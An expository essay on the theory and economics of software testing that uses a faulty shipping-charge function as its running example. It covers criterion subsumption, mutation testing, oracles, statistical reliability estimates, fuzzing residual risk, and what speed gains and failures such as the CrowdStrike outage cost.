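The manager's rule does worse because it drops the orders from 26 to 50. Frankl and Weyuker found a stronger relation than subsumption that prevents this. The stricter criterion must divide each range of the weaker one into smaller ranges that together cover all of it, and must not use the same smaller range twice. A rule that required one order from each of the ranges 1 to 25, 26 to 50 and 51 to 100 would qualify and would find the fault 4% of the time, but it needs three tests. Picking two orders at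 random from 1 to 50 and one from 51 to 100 would find the fault 3.96% of the time, so almost all of the gain comes from the extra test.

In 1996 Zhu proved that subsumption does imply better fault detection if the tester chooses tests without regard to the criterion and uses it only to decide when to stop. If the shop's tester draws orders at random from 1 to 100 until she has full branch coverage, she needs three tests on average and finds the fault about 3.0% of the time. If she continues until she has also satisfied the manager's rule, she needs about 4.7 tests and finds it about 4.5% of the time. The stricter rule can never make her stop sooner, so it can never make her miss a fault she would otherwise have found, but again it improves detection by making her run more tests.

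Zhu's result gives no such guarantee when a person or coding agent writes tests to raise a score. Zhu and colleagues point out that subsumption compares what criteria require of a test suite, not how well they expose faults.

### What mutation testing assumes

Mutation testing addresses faults more directly because it starts from possible mistakes. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward gave the usual justification for it in 1978. *Software Testing* (2010), a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland, summarizes the two assumptions behind that justification. The *competent programmer* assumption is that a faulty program is close to a correct one. The *coupling effect* is the assumption that tests good enough to detect simple faults will also detect most complex ones.

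A strong form of the first assumption restores a guarantee like that of 1975. Suppose that a correct version of the program is among the mutants, that every test asserts the right answer, that the suite kills every mutant whose behaviour differs from the original's, and that the original passes every test. If the correct version behaved differently from the original, some test would produce different outputs from the two. The original's output would be wrong, so the original would fail that test. Since the original passes every test, it must behave the same way as the correct version and is therefore correct.

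The shipping function meets the condition about mutants, since changing `>` to `>=` corrects it. The condition fails when the programmer has left something out. If the shop also ships free to members, and the function doesn't check for membership, changing a single operator or number won't produce the correct program.

Mutation testing relies on the coupling effect because a correct version may be several changes away, and testing every combination of changes takes too much computation. A program with 1,000 single-change mutants has nearly 500,000 pairs of changes. Testers hope that a suite that kills all 1,000 mutants will also kill nearly all of the pairs.

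This is a tendency, and exceptions are easy to construct. Suppose orders can include cents, and the original function is changed in two ways: `>` becomes `>=`, and 50 becomes 51. A suite with orders of 20, 50, 51 and 80 kills each change separately, the first at 50 and the second at 51. Together, the changes give free shipping at 51 or more. That version survives because it returns the same charges as the original for all four orders. But it charges 5 dollars on an order of 50.50, where the original charges nothing. Logic cannot establish how often real faults escape in this way, so that has to be measured in experiments.

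### Adding the oracle

All of these results assume that somebody can recognise a wrong answer. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) made that assumption explicit. It builds on John Gourlay's 1983 framework, which described testing in terms of programs, specifications and tests, with a single fixed judge of the results. Gourlay required this judge to accept correct programs but not to reject faulty ones, so a judge that accepted everything would have qualified. The paper replaced this judge with a set of possible oracles, making the choice of oracle part of the theory.

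Staats and colleagues define two properties of an oracle on a given test. It is *complete* if it accepts the result whenever the result is correct, and *sound* if it accepts the result only when it is correct. An oracle that requires exactly 1⅓ and so rejects 1.3334 is incomplete if the user doesn't need that much precision. An oracle that checks only some of a program's outputs is usually unsound, because it misses mistakes in the others. Staats and colleagues consider sound oracles rare in practice. The bad shipping test, which asserts a charge of 5 on an order of 50, has neither property, since it accepts the wrong charge and rejects the right one.

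A suite can falsely accept a program because its oracle is unsound or because an input is missing, as with the tests at 80 and 20. False rejection comes only from an incomplete oracle, because a correct program will pass on any input if the oracle accepts every correct result. A programmer who wants fewer false rejections should therefore check the assertions first.

The choice of oracle can reverse the ranking of two criteria. Staats and colleagues describe a program that reads a number at each step and should output the number from the step before, starting with 0. The program mistakenly doubles each number when storing it in an internal variable. Each input is one of the 100 whole numbers from −49 to 50. One criterion requires all 100 possible one-step tests, while the other requires only one two-step test with random inputs. The table shows the chance that each criterion's tests find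 the fault.

| What the oracle checks | All 100 one-step tests | One two-step test |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 0% | 99% |
| Output and internal variable | 100% | 99.99% |

A one-step test outputs only the initial 0, which is correct, so an oracle that checks only the output misses the fault in all 100 tests. A two-step test outputs the doubled first number, which is wrong unless that number was 0. If the oracle also checks the internal variable, the one-step tests are certain to expose the fault, while the two-step test misses it only when both inputs are 0. Staats and colleagues conclude that a comparison of criteria is meaningful only if it uses the same oracle throughout. They complain that reports of testing experiments often omit which oracle was used.

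Mutation testing fits this framework because its score depends on the assertions as well as the inputs. *Checked coverage*, a measure in Hossain and Dwyer's survey, extends ordinary coverage to account for assertions too. It counts a statement only if the statement influences a value that an assertion checks. Unlike ordinary coverage, it would fall to zero if the programmer deleted the assertions from her tests at 80 and 20. With the assertions in place, it would be 100%, but the suite would still miss the fault at 50.

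Sometimes nobody can say what the right output is, but people know how outputs should relate to one another. *Metamorphic testing* checks these relations. In the shop, for example, a larger order should never cost more to ship than a smaller one. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposes a criterion that requires the tester to check each starting input with at least k different relations. It sets a minimum because no one can list all the relations that a correct program must satisfy. In experiments on seven programs, suites that scored higher usually detected more faults. The relation about larger orders would not reveal the shipping fault, because the faulty function charges 5 dollars for orders up to 50 and nothing for larger ones, which satisfies the relation.

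### What a ranking would need

If one suite contains all the tests and assertions of another, and its oracle never rejects a correct result, it detects every fault that the smaller suite detects. Staats and colleagues prove that adding assertions never weakens an oracle, whatever the tests, as long as the oracle still accepts every correct result. The shop's correct tests at 20, 50 and 80 therefore rank at least as high as those at 20 and 80. This ranking does not account for cost, and it does not apply when neither suite contains the other.

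Suppose the shop's program has both the fault at 50 and the fault in discounts above 1,000 dollars. One suite tests orders of 20, 80 and 50, and another tests 20, 80 and 2,000. Both have three tests, and each finds a fault the other misses. To decide which is better, the shop would need to know how often customers place orders of each kind and what each wrong charge costs. If the faults were still unknown, it would also need to know which mistakes its programmers were likely to make.

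A general theory would need that information for each program, and would also have to account for the oracle and the code's structure. Staats and colleagues noted in 2011 that nobody had systematically studied which criterion suits which kind of program or oracle. The shop can most easily find out how often different orders occur, because it can count them in its sales records.

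## How well tests can estimate the chance of failure

With those sales records, the programmer can ask how likely the program is to fail on the next order, instead of how thorough her tests are. The answer has a unit, failures per order, so it fits the metrologists' definition of measurement better than coverage or a mutation score does. But this failure rate is a property of the program, and only indirectly of the tests.

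Software has a chance of failure because nobody can predict which inputs it will receive, as Butler and Finelli (1993) explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Code doesn't wear out, and a program is either right or wrong on each input, so the same order always gets the same charge. The *operational profile* is the set of probabilities with which different inputs occur in real use. If 1 order in 200 comes to exactly 50 dollars, the shop's faulty program has a failure probability of 1 in 200, or 0.005.

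### Counting tests that pass

Suppose the programmer picks test orders at random according to the profile and checks each charge. If q is the program's failure probability, one test passes with probability 1 − q. If the tests are independent, meaning that one pick doesn't affect the next, the chance that all n of them pass is:

chance of no failure = (1 − q)ⁿ

For the fault at 50, the chance that 100 random orders all pass is about 61%, and for 1,000 orders it is 0.7%.

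In practice she doesn't know q and wants to show that it is small, say below 1 in 10,000. A program that failed on 1 order in 10,000 would pass n tests in a row with probability (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which falls to 1% when n is ln 0.01 / ln 0.9999, or about 46,050. A program that failed more often would be even less likely to pass them all. So if all 46,050 tests pass, a statistician would say with 99% confidence that q is below 1 in 10,000. The probability that q is that low may not be 99%, because it also depends on what she had reason to believe before testing.

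For small q, the number of tests needed is about 4.6/q at 99% confidence and 3/q at 95%. Showing that a program fails a tenth as often takes ten times as many tests. The formula doesn't depend on the program's length, so a million-line program needs no more tests than the shipping function.

If a test fails, she corrects the fault and starts counting again with new orders, because the correction may have introduced another fault. Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a bad correction can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a correction is to run the program for a long time afterwards.

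By this standard, an ordinary test suite shows very little. If three random orders all pass, we can conclude with 99% confidence only that q is below 79%. The programmer's own tests at 20, 50 and 80 don't justify even that conclusion, because she chose them herself rather than at random.

### One failure in a billion hours

A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. The official figure excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini consider it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantify the other risks. They also argue that the requirement is not excessive, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

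Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to verify a similar requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A flight control program that handles 10 inputs a second receives 360,000 per flight, so it may fail on only about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵. A single copy that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would come after an average of 114 years. Showing with 99% confidence that the program meets the requirement would take 4.6 times as long, with no failures during the test.

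They then asked whether *reliability growth models* could shorten the testing time. These models use a program's failures during testing to predict how reliable it will be after each correction. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one correction to 0.0008 after six. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the flight requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

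Frequent failures tend to show up first, so each later correction takes more testing to reach and improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini report that between the 40th and 130th failures of a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if a program has run without failure for some period, an observer with no prior opinion should give it a 50:50 chance of running without failure for at least as long again. An observer who wants even odds of a billion more hours without failure must therefore first see a billion such hours, unless other evidence gives good reason for confidence.

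They found the other evidence too weak to fill the gap. If a development method has succeeded in all ten previous projects, the same kind of reasoning gives it only an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding in the next one. A mathematical proof of correctness applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. Running several independently written versions and taking a vote helps less than one might hope, because the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

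These limits vary by program. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a day but takes only a tenth of a second to test on each could meet their requirement after 1.3 years of testing. With one input a month, 16 days would be enough. They did not think this difference in speed would help with flight control, where inputs arrive continually.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their message still valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the oracle and the software running the tests were correct. Their example was the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor, which was to fail on no more than one demand in a billion. Showing this with 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion failure-free tests.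 A computer that tests a small function a million times a second could run that many in 77 minutes, but the result would be worthless if the oracle overlooked one kind of wrong answer.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software, but notes that these tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Ashmore (*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case, so standards are unlikely to require such measurement. He adds that people who only follow a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk where measurement is possible.

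### Random tests against chosen ones

Programmers rarely pick test inputs at random. They usually divide the possible inputs into groups and test at least one from each, a method called *partition testing*. In path coverage, for example, each group contains the inputs that follow one path through the program. In 1984 Duran and Ntafos ran simulations suggesting that random testing may often find more errors than partition testing for the same effort, which challenged the common view that random testing is the worst way to test.

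The shipping function shows how either method can be more likely to find the fault. Suppose again that orders range from 1 to 100 whole dollars, all equally likely. The table gives the chance of finding the fault with one or more random picks from each group, and with the same total number of picks from the whole range.

| Groups of orders | Tests per group | Partition testing | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
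| 1–50 and 51–100 | 1 and 1 | 2.00% | 1.99% |
| 1–90 and 91–100 | 1 and 1 | 1.11% | 1.99% |
| 1–90 and 91–100 | 9 and 1 | 9.57% | 9.56% |
| 1–49, 50 alone, and 51–100 | 1, 1 and 1 | 100% | 2.97% |

When the groups contain 90 and 10 orders and each gets one test, partition testing does worse than random testing because half its tests go to a tenth of the orders. It never does worse if the number of tests in each group is proportional to the group's size, but the gain is then usually small. Elaine Weyuker and Bingchiang Jeng showed in 1991 that partition testing can be better than random testing, worse, or equally good, depending on how the failing inputs are distributed among the groups.

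Partition testing is far better only where 50 has a group of its own, and a programmer makes such a group only if she suspects a fault there. Hamlet and Taylor (1988) found more generally, in *Partition testing does not inspire confidence*, that partition testing is more valuable than random testing only when the groups closely follow the faults people expect and there is a good chance of failure. They considered partition testing, as people usually practise it, of little value for gaining confidence from tests that pass.

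In the 1990 version of the paper, Hamlet and Taylor distinguish between testing to find failures and testing to gain confidence. A test at 50 is meant to find failures. If it passes, the programmer has ruled out one mistake, but she still can't estimate how often the program fails on other inputs.

The time each test takes also matters. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (2014) compares random testing with an ideal method that divides the inputs into groups on which the program is either always right or always wrong, then tests one input from each group. The ideal method needs fewer tests, but working out the groups takes time, and if that takes too long, random testing finds errors faster. In the shop, random testing needs 100 orders on average to reach the fault, while three chosen tests are certain to include it, so choosing is slower if each chosen test takes more than about 33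 times as long as a random one. Random tests can be quick enough for a chip maker to run on a very large scale.

### Judging a method by the program it leaves behind

Most of this dispute was about which method is more likely to find a failure. In *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) proposed comparing methods instead by how often the program still fails after testing, assuming that programmers correct every fault the tests reveal.

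The tester who finds more faults can end up with the less reliable program. Suppose that, besides the fault at 50, the shop's program has ten faults that each affect one order in a million. One tester looks in unusual places and fixes all ten but misses the fault at 50, so her program still fails on 1 order in 200. Another tester runs 1,000 random orders, which gives him a 99.3% chance of finding the fault at 50. If he fixes only that fault, his program fails on 1 order in 100,000. It is then 500 times as reliable as hers, even though it has ten times as many faults.

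Real programs can have many such rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Random testing does not always do best on this measure. After the correction at 50, another 1,000 random orders would have only about a 1% chance of finding any of the remaining ten faults, and a tester who guessed where they were would do much better. Frankl and colleagues also show cases where each approach does better. Random testing also has the advantage of measuring reliability as it goes, since a long run without failures puts an upper limit on q.

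Delivered reliability is closer to what the programmer wants to know about her tests than coverage or a mutation score. If she knew q before and after testing, the difference would show how many failures per order the tests had prevented. Researchers can calculate this difference in experiments on programs whose faults they already know. In ordinary work, she would need a large random sample to measure q even once, and once she had that sample, she might not need the other tests.

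### Behaviours seen only once

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count the species in a forest, because their sample never contains all of them. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied ecologists' methods to *fuzzers*, tools that automatically generate many inputs and check for crashes or other errors. Each input corresponds to a caught animal, and the program's behaviour on that input, such as the path it takes through the code, corresponds to the animal's species.

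The chance that the next input will show a new behaviour is roughly the number of behaviours seen exactly once, f₁, divided by the number of inputs so far, n:

chance of a new behaviour ≈ f₁ / n

If a fuzzer runs 10,000 inputs and sees 12 behaviours only once each, the estimated chance that the next input will reveal a new behaviour is 12/10,000, or 0.0012. The fuzzer should find a new behaviour about once every 833 inputs.

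This works because any of the 10,000 inputs could have come last. The last input's behaviour would have been new only if no other input showed it, which is true of exactly 12 inputs. So 12 in 10,000 is a reasonable guess for the chance that the next input will show new behaviour. The estimator goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces it through the effort to break the German Enigma cipher.

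If no test has failed so far, the probability of finding a new species is also an upper limit on the probability of failure. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, counts a run that fails as a different species from a run that takes the same path and works, so the first failure would be a new species. The true probability of failure may be much lower, since most new behaviours are not errors.

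However, the formula for failure-free tests usually gives a tighter limit if the oracle can check every output. If 10,000 independent inputs produce no failures, q is below 0.00046 with 99% confidence, compared with the estimate of 0.0012 for new behaviours. The species count is more useful when people can check only a few outputs. If the program is always right or always wrong within each species, a person can check one output per species, and then only unseen species can contain undetected errors.

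That condition fails for the shipping function if each of its two branches counts as a species. After 10,000 orders, each branch has occurred thousands of times, so f₁ is zero and the estimated chance of seeing a new species is zero. A fuzzer that detects only crashes would report no problem, although the program charges 1 customer in 200 the wrong amount. Böhme states that the guarantees cover only the kinds of error the oracle can detect.

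Böhme also answers an objection that John Rushby raised in 1992. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour changes smoothly between them, whereas software can behave very differently on two almost identical inputs. Rushby concluded that testers have little reason to extrapolate from the inputs they have tried to the rest. Böhme replies that the estimate uses only how often each behaviour occurred, so it doesn't assume smoothness. A program can be correct at 49 and 51 but fail at 50, and that failure still has a definite chance of turning up in a random sample.

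### When the fuzzer changes what it samples

Böhme's main example is a week-long run of the popular fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of which had occurred only once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would find a new path. After 24 hours, the number of paths seen only once had fallen to 95, and the estimated chance to 0.8 in a million.

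A related formula estimates the total number of paths by also using the number seen exactly twice. It gives about 6,370 paths from the counts at 12 hours and about 5,200 from those at 24 hours. AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the 24-hour estimate was too low and the 12-hour estimate was probably too high.

One likely source of inaccuracy is that AFL does not sample from a fixed profile. It keeps inputs that reach new code and makes small changes to them to produce more. Its chance of reaching a particular error can therefore rise during a run, while the estimate uses counts from the whole run. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the original estimators put the risk substantially too low for such adaptive fuzzers. An engineer who stopped when the estimate looked acceptable might have needed to continue for many times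 as long. The paper proposed two new kinds of estimator to correct this.

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) corrects the opposite error, an overestimate that arises when researchers count pieces of code instead of whole paths. A single unusual input can run hundreds of new pieces. In the paper's example, the 100th input raises the number of pieces seen only once (f₁) from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the number of inputs (n) gives the estimated probability, f₁/n, which jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that run at least one piece no other input has run. That count rises only from 2 to 3, so the estimate is 0.03.

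A comparison of the two methods on eight programs used a fuzzer that sampled from a fixed distribution. In one 24-hour run on the font library FreeType, 425 pieces of code were each reached by only one input, and just 59 inputs accounted for all of them. When the fuzzer ran for the same number of inputs again, 58 of the new inputs reached new code, almost exactly as the new method predicted. Across the eight programs, the new method's median error was about a fifth of the old method's.

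This is good evidence that testers can predict the discovery of new code, but their predictions of errors are much rougher. In a separate test on four programs with known bugs, the new method overestimated the chance of finding another bug by factors of roughly 40 to 350, compared with about 120 to 3,600 for the old one. An engineer who relied on the new method would err on the side of caution but might test for far too long.

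Estimates are still unreliable for adaptive fuzzers. When Lee and Böhme tested the estimators from 2021, one was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program and the other was too high. Their own improved version was still too high by a factor of about 33 on average. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) had more success predicting how quickly such a fuzzer will reach new code. On four of five programs, the method in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* had errors at least ten times lower than an existing method's. In 2026, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues examined the hypothesis that the bias is smallest when as many behaviours have occurred once as have occurred twice.

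### AI-written programs that meet the assumptions

The formula for estimating the chance of failure from failure-free tests requires independent tests, a known operational profile from which the programmer can sample realistic inputs, and a working oracle for recognising wrong outputs. These requirements are the same whether a person or a model wrote the code.

The profile can change even when the code doesn't. If the shop advertised free shipping on orders of 50 dollars, such orders might rise from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10, and the faulty program would fail 20 times as often. The tests aren't independent if all the orders come from one holiday, or if the way the program handles an order depends on earlier ones. An oracle that detects each failure only half the time doubles the number of tests needed, to about 92,000 for the claim of 1 in 10,000. If it never detects a certain kind of failure,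 no number of tests can rule that kind out.

AI-written replacements for existing programs are the best candidates for this kind of estimate. When Luu's agent made ripgrep faster, for example, the original program could serve as the oracle, and a record of real searches could serve as the profile. A run of 46,050 matching results would show, with 99% confidence, that the two versions differ on fewer than 1 search in 10,000. They might still share old faults, as the shop's two versions did.

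Data compression also has a natural oracle, because decompressing a compressed file must give back the original. The programmer can test a sample of the files that people normally compress. These tests would not show that the decompressor is safe against attackers, who choose inputs to cause failures and so do not follow the usual profile.

The assumptions are hardest to meet for new applications that have no users yet or whose outputs only a person can judge. They are also hard to meet for programs that run for months and depend on everything that happened before, because each independent test would have to be a realistic history of use.

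Coding agents revise code in response to failed tests, so the final version needs to be tested on inputs the agent has not seen. Otherwise, it may simply fit the old ones. Trying many versions also raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. If an agent produced 1,000 versions that each failed on 1 input in 10,000, about ten of them would pass 46,050 random tests. Reducing the chance that even one passes to below 1% would take about 115,000 tests per version, only 2.5 times as many. For a small function with a fast, reliable oracle, estimating the chance of failure this way is therefore practical even when an agent makes many attempts.

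## What speed and failures are worth, and who sees the money

To convert a failure rate into money, you need to know what each failure costs. Suppose the shop takes 100,000 orders a year, and 1 in 200 comes to exactly 50 dollars. The fault then overcharges 500 customers by 5 dollars each, or 2,500 dollars in all. The programmer's speed-up saves 15 seconds a night, or about an hour and a half of computing a year. If the computer costs 1 dollar an hour to run, that saves about 1.50 dollars.

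The fault matters far more than the speed-up, but both would appear as gains in the shop's accounts, the speed-up as a slightly lower computer bill and the fault as 2,500 dollars of extra income. The customers lose that money, and the shop will notice the fault only if they complain or go elsewhere. Programmers say that people can see the value of performance and not the value of testing, but whether that is true depends partly on whose accounts the money appears in.

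### Savings on the computer bill

Speed is worth a lot to a company that runs many computers. In *When to Hire a Computer Performance Engineering Team*, Brendan Gregg (2025) says that in its first couple of years, a new team can likely halve what a company spends on the machines and services that run its software. He reasons that most companies without a central team do performance work in scattered projects, so many easy improvements remain. The savings depend on the team's skill and how much performance work its colleagues have already done. In later years, he considers savings of 5% good and 10% great, and says a novice team might manage only 2%.

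Gregg, a performance engineer then at Intel and earlier at Netflix, advises companies in his post to hire performance engineers. He offers no company's accounts as evidence for the halving, explaining that companies usually keep such figures secret because they can reveal growth or confidential discounts. He also says that savings of 5% a year multiply to 28% after five years, but five successive 5% cuts reduce a bill by only about 23%.

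Gregg's example of a savings report shows that performance engineers also infer part of the value. A company cuts its yearly bill by 3 million dollars, from 60 million to 57 million, while its number of users grows by 3%. Gregg counts a saving of 5 million, because at the old cost per user the company would have paid 61.8 million. The company never received that larger bill, but it can be calculated from numbers the company already has.

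Google has published savings in processor cores instead of dollars. *ECO* (Lin, Maas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to find and rewrite wasteful code. Google put more than 6,400 of its changes into production and saved the equivalent of several hundred thousand cores, after adjusting for differences between processors. Google measured the savings with a profiler that samples all its running applications. Generating 10,000 changes would cost about $3,000 in model fees.

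ECO also checks each change with automated tests and other methods before a person reviews it. These checks rejected 16% of the changes meant to avoid unnecessary copying, 20% of those that reserved memory in advance, and 37% of those that rewrote lookups in a data structure called a map. The rewritten lookups often changed the program's behaviour in subtle ways. Lin and colleagues count the cores that the successful changes saved but put no value on the failures that the checks prevented. Google had to withdraw fewer than 0.5% of the changes it submitted, so the checks and human review probably prevented many failures.

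Meta, the owner of Facebook, estimates how much computing power it saves by preventing slowdowns. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes two systems that look for *regressions*, here meaning changes that make software use more computing power. One, FBDetect, can detect an increase as small as 0.005%. A single Meta platform, which runs on more than half a million machines, has about 800 regressions a year. About a tenth of these raise processor use by only 0.005% to 0.01%, but together they would have wasted around 4,000 servers. That figure is plausible, since 80 regressions of 0.01% on 500,000 machines add up to 4,000 machines.

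So the value of prevention can sometimes be measured. Meta can estimate what it saved by stopping a regression because it measured the extra computing and knows how many machines would have run the slower code. The estimate assumes that the regression would have stayed in place, but engineers might have found some of the larger regressions another way.

According to Meta (2026), the efficiency programme that includes FBDetect has recovered hundreds of megawatts of power, and AI agents now write many of the fixes for engineers to review. Meta gives no total in dollars, but using 100 megawatts throughout a year (876 million kilowatt-hours) would cost about 44 million dollars at an assumed price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

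### What a tenth of a second earns

Speed can also raise income, and a company can measure this with a controlled experiment. *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (Kohavi et al., 2013) describes one at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. For two weeks, Bing delayed its pages by 100 milliseconds for 10% of users and by 250 milliseconds for another 10%. From the difference in revenue, the researchers estimated that every 100 milliseconds of speed-up was worth 0.6% of revenue. They calculated that an engineer who saved 10 milliseconds more than covered the cost of employing them for a year.

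Bing chose the users at random, so the delay is the only likely explanation for the difference. The estimate assumes that speeding pages up helps as much as slowing them down hurts, and another business might find a different effect. An online shop with 100 million dollars in sales would gain 600,000 dollars from the same percentage increase. Our small shop would gain nothing from a faster nightly batch, because no customer waits for it.

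A company could run a similar experiment on testing by giving a less tested version to randomly chosen users. It would learn something about common failures, but a failure that affects one user in a million would probably not appear in a group of 10,000. If it did appear, it might do far more harm than a short delay.

### How NIST reached 59.5 billion dollars

Without such experiments, estimates of what faults cost have mostly relied on surveys. The best-known figure comes from *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) commissioned from the Research Triangle Institute. It put the cost of inadequate testing at 59.5 billion dollars a year, about 0.6% of the American economy at the time. Researchers surveyed two industries, calculated a cost per person, and multiplied it by national employment.

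| Who bears the cost | Number of people | Cost per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 302,000 testers | $69,945 | $21.2 billion |
| Software users in manufacturing | 25.0 million employees | $459 | $11.5 billion |
| Software users in services | 74.1 million employees | $362 | $26.9 billion |

The number of testers is itself an estimate. The researchers counted 10% of the time of the country's computer programmers and 35% of its software engineers' time as testing, based on interviews.

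For developers, the cost is the difference between present practice and a hypothetical case in which they make just as many mistakes but find every bug in the stage of development where they introduced it. In the first industry, car and aircraft manufacturing, finding bugs that early would reduce the average time to fix one from 3.9 hours to 2.4. Those numbers come from four completed interviews at three software vendors. The researchers spoke to ten vendors in all, but most of the others had no figures to give, usually because they didn't track their bugs.

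The estimate of user costs draws on a larger sample of 179 car and aircraft manufacturers and 98 financial firms. But these two industries made up only 5% of the economy, and NIST warns that other industries may differ and that the national figures are approximations. NIST also left out government employees, households and software whose failure could kill people. Including them would raise the total.

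People therefore can't use the 59.5 billion as the amount that better testing would save. When the researchers asked about improvements that seemed feasible, the figure fell to 22.2 billion. The 59.5 billion also isn't the total cost of software failures, since it leaves out some of the worst. A company can't use it to work out what its own test suite is worth either, because the researchers didn't compare companies with better and worse tests.

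Users bear 64% of the cost, so a developer who pays for better tests receives only about a third of the benefit, unless customers will pay more for reliable software. Users' costs also fall more slowly than the number of errors. The financial firms expected that halving the errors would cut the cost of major failures by 32% but the cost of backup systems by only 19%, since even a few remaining errors would justify keeping the backups.

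### A total 40 times as large

A newer report, *The Cost of Poor Software Quality in the US* (2022), estimates that poor software quality cost the country at least $2.41 trillion that year, about 40 times NIST's figure and roughly 10% of the American economy. The report comes from CISQ, the Consortium for Information & Software Quality, which develops standards for measuring software quality.

Software had become much more widespread in those twenty years, but the two studies also count different things. CISQ built its first estimate, in 2018, from published figures for old systems that are hard to maintain, losses from failures, troubled or cancelled projects, the work of finding and fixing defects, and *technical debt* (the future work that shortcuts in the code will require). Synopsys' *Software Quality Issues in the U.S. Cost an Estimated $2.41 Trillion* (2022), an announcement by a co-sponsor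 that sold testing tools, says the total includes losses from cyber-attacks that exploit existing weaknesses. Better tests might have prevented some of these losses, but not the loss when a company cancels a project because nobody wants the product.

The growth in CISQ's estimate is also mostly inflation. The 2020 estimate was 2.08 trillion dollars, and the report puts inflation over the next two years at 15%. That would raise the 2020 figure to 2.39 trillion, which leaves less than 1% of real growth. CISQ still concludes that software quality appears to be getting worse, and supports this with a list of recent failures. We can't learn much about the value of testing from either the total or its growth.

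### Whether a late fix costs 100 times more

Advocates of testing often argue that a bug that costs 1 dollar to fix early costs 100 dollars to fix after release. Barry Boehm popularised ratios of this size in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, using data from large projects of the 1970s. Boehm and Victor Basili repeated the figure in their 2001 paper *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, but added that the ratio was closer to 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems.

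Many presentations credit a chart to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". Laurent Bossavit, who investigated the origins of such claims in *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, traced the chart to course notes from 1981, with no known study behind them.

The vendors in NIST's car and aircraft survey also gave a ratio of about 5, estimating 2 hours to fix a coding error found during coding and 10 hours for one found after release. For errors that arose when developers joined the parts of a program together, the time rose from 4 hours to 16, a ratio of 4.

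A larger study, *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* by Tim Menzies and colleagues, examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial increase in the effort needed to fix problems later. The projects used a disciplined method in which developers record their time closely, and that discipline may have kept late problems manageable. Still, the finding shows that a hundredfold increase is not a general law.

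Even a reliable ratio would measure only the work of repair, which can be cheap even when the failure was extremely expensive. Changing `>` to `>=` in the shipping function takes a few seconds whenever it is done, but until then the total overcharged grows with every order of exactly 50 dollars.

### The twenty-first field

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 is a good example. The company sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. That morning it sent customers an update to its rules for detecting attacks. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many computers could not restart properly, and people had to repair them by hand.

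CrowdStrike explained the fault in a root-cause analysis the following month. One type of rule had 21 fields, but the software supplied values for only 20. The company's tests didn't catch this because they used a "wildcard", which matches any value, for the last field, so the software never read the missing value. Earlier updates had also used the wildcard and worked. The July update was the first to require a particular value there, and the software read past the end of its list and crashed. Like the shop's orders of 80 and 20, the tests ran the faulty code with inputs that didn't trigger the fault.

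Parametrix, a company that models outages for insurers, estimated that the CrowdStrike outage directly cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights, estimated its own loss at around $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyer replied that its contract with Delta limited any liability to single-digit millions. Delta disputed this and sued. If the limit holds, CrowdStrike will pay at most 2% of what Delta says it lost.

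A test with a specific value in the twenty-first field shouldn't be valued at the full 5.4 billion dollars, because the same report lists other missing safeguards. The software didn't check that it was reading within its list, a program that validated new rules contained a mistake, and CrowdStrike sent the update to everyone at once instead of trying it on a few customers first. Any of these safeguards could have prevented the outage or made it much smaller, so crediting each with the full 5.4 billion would count the same loss several times.

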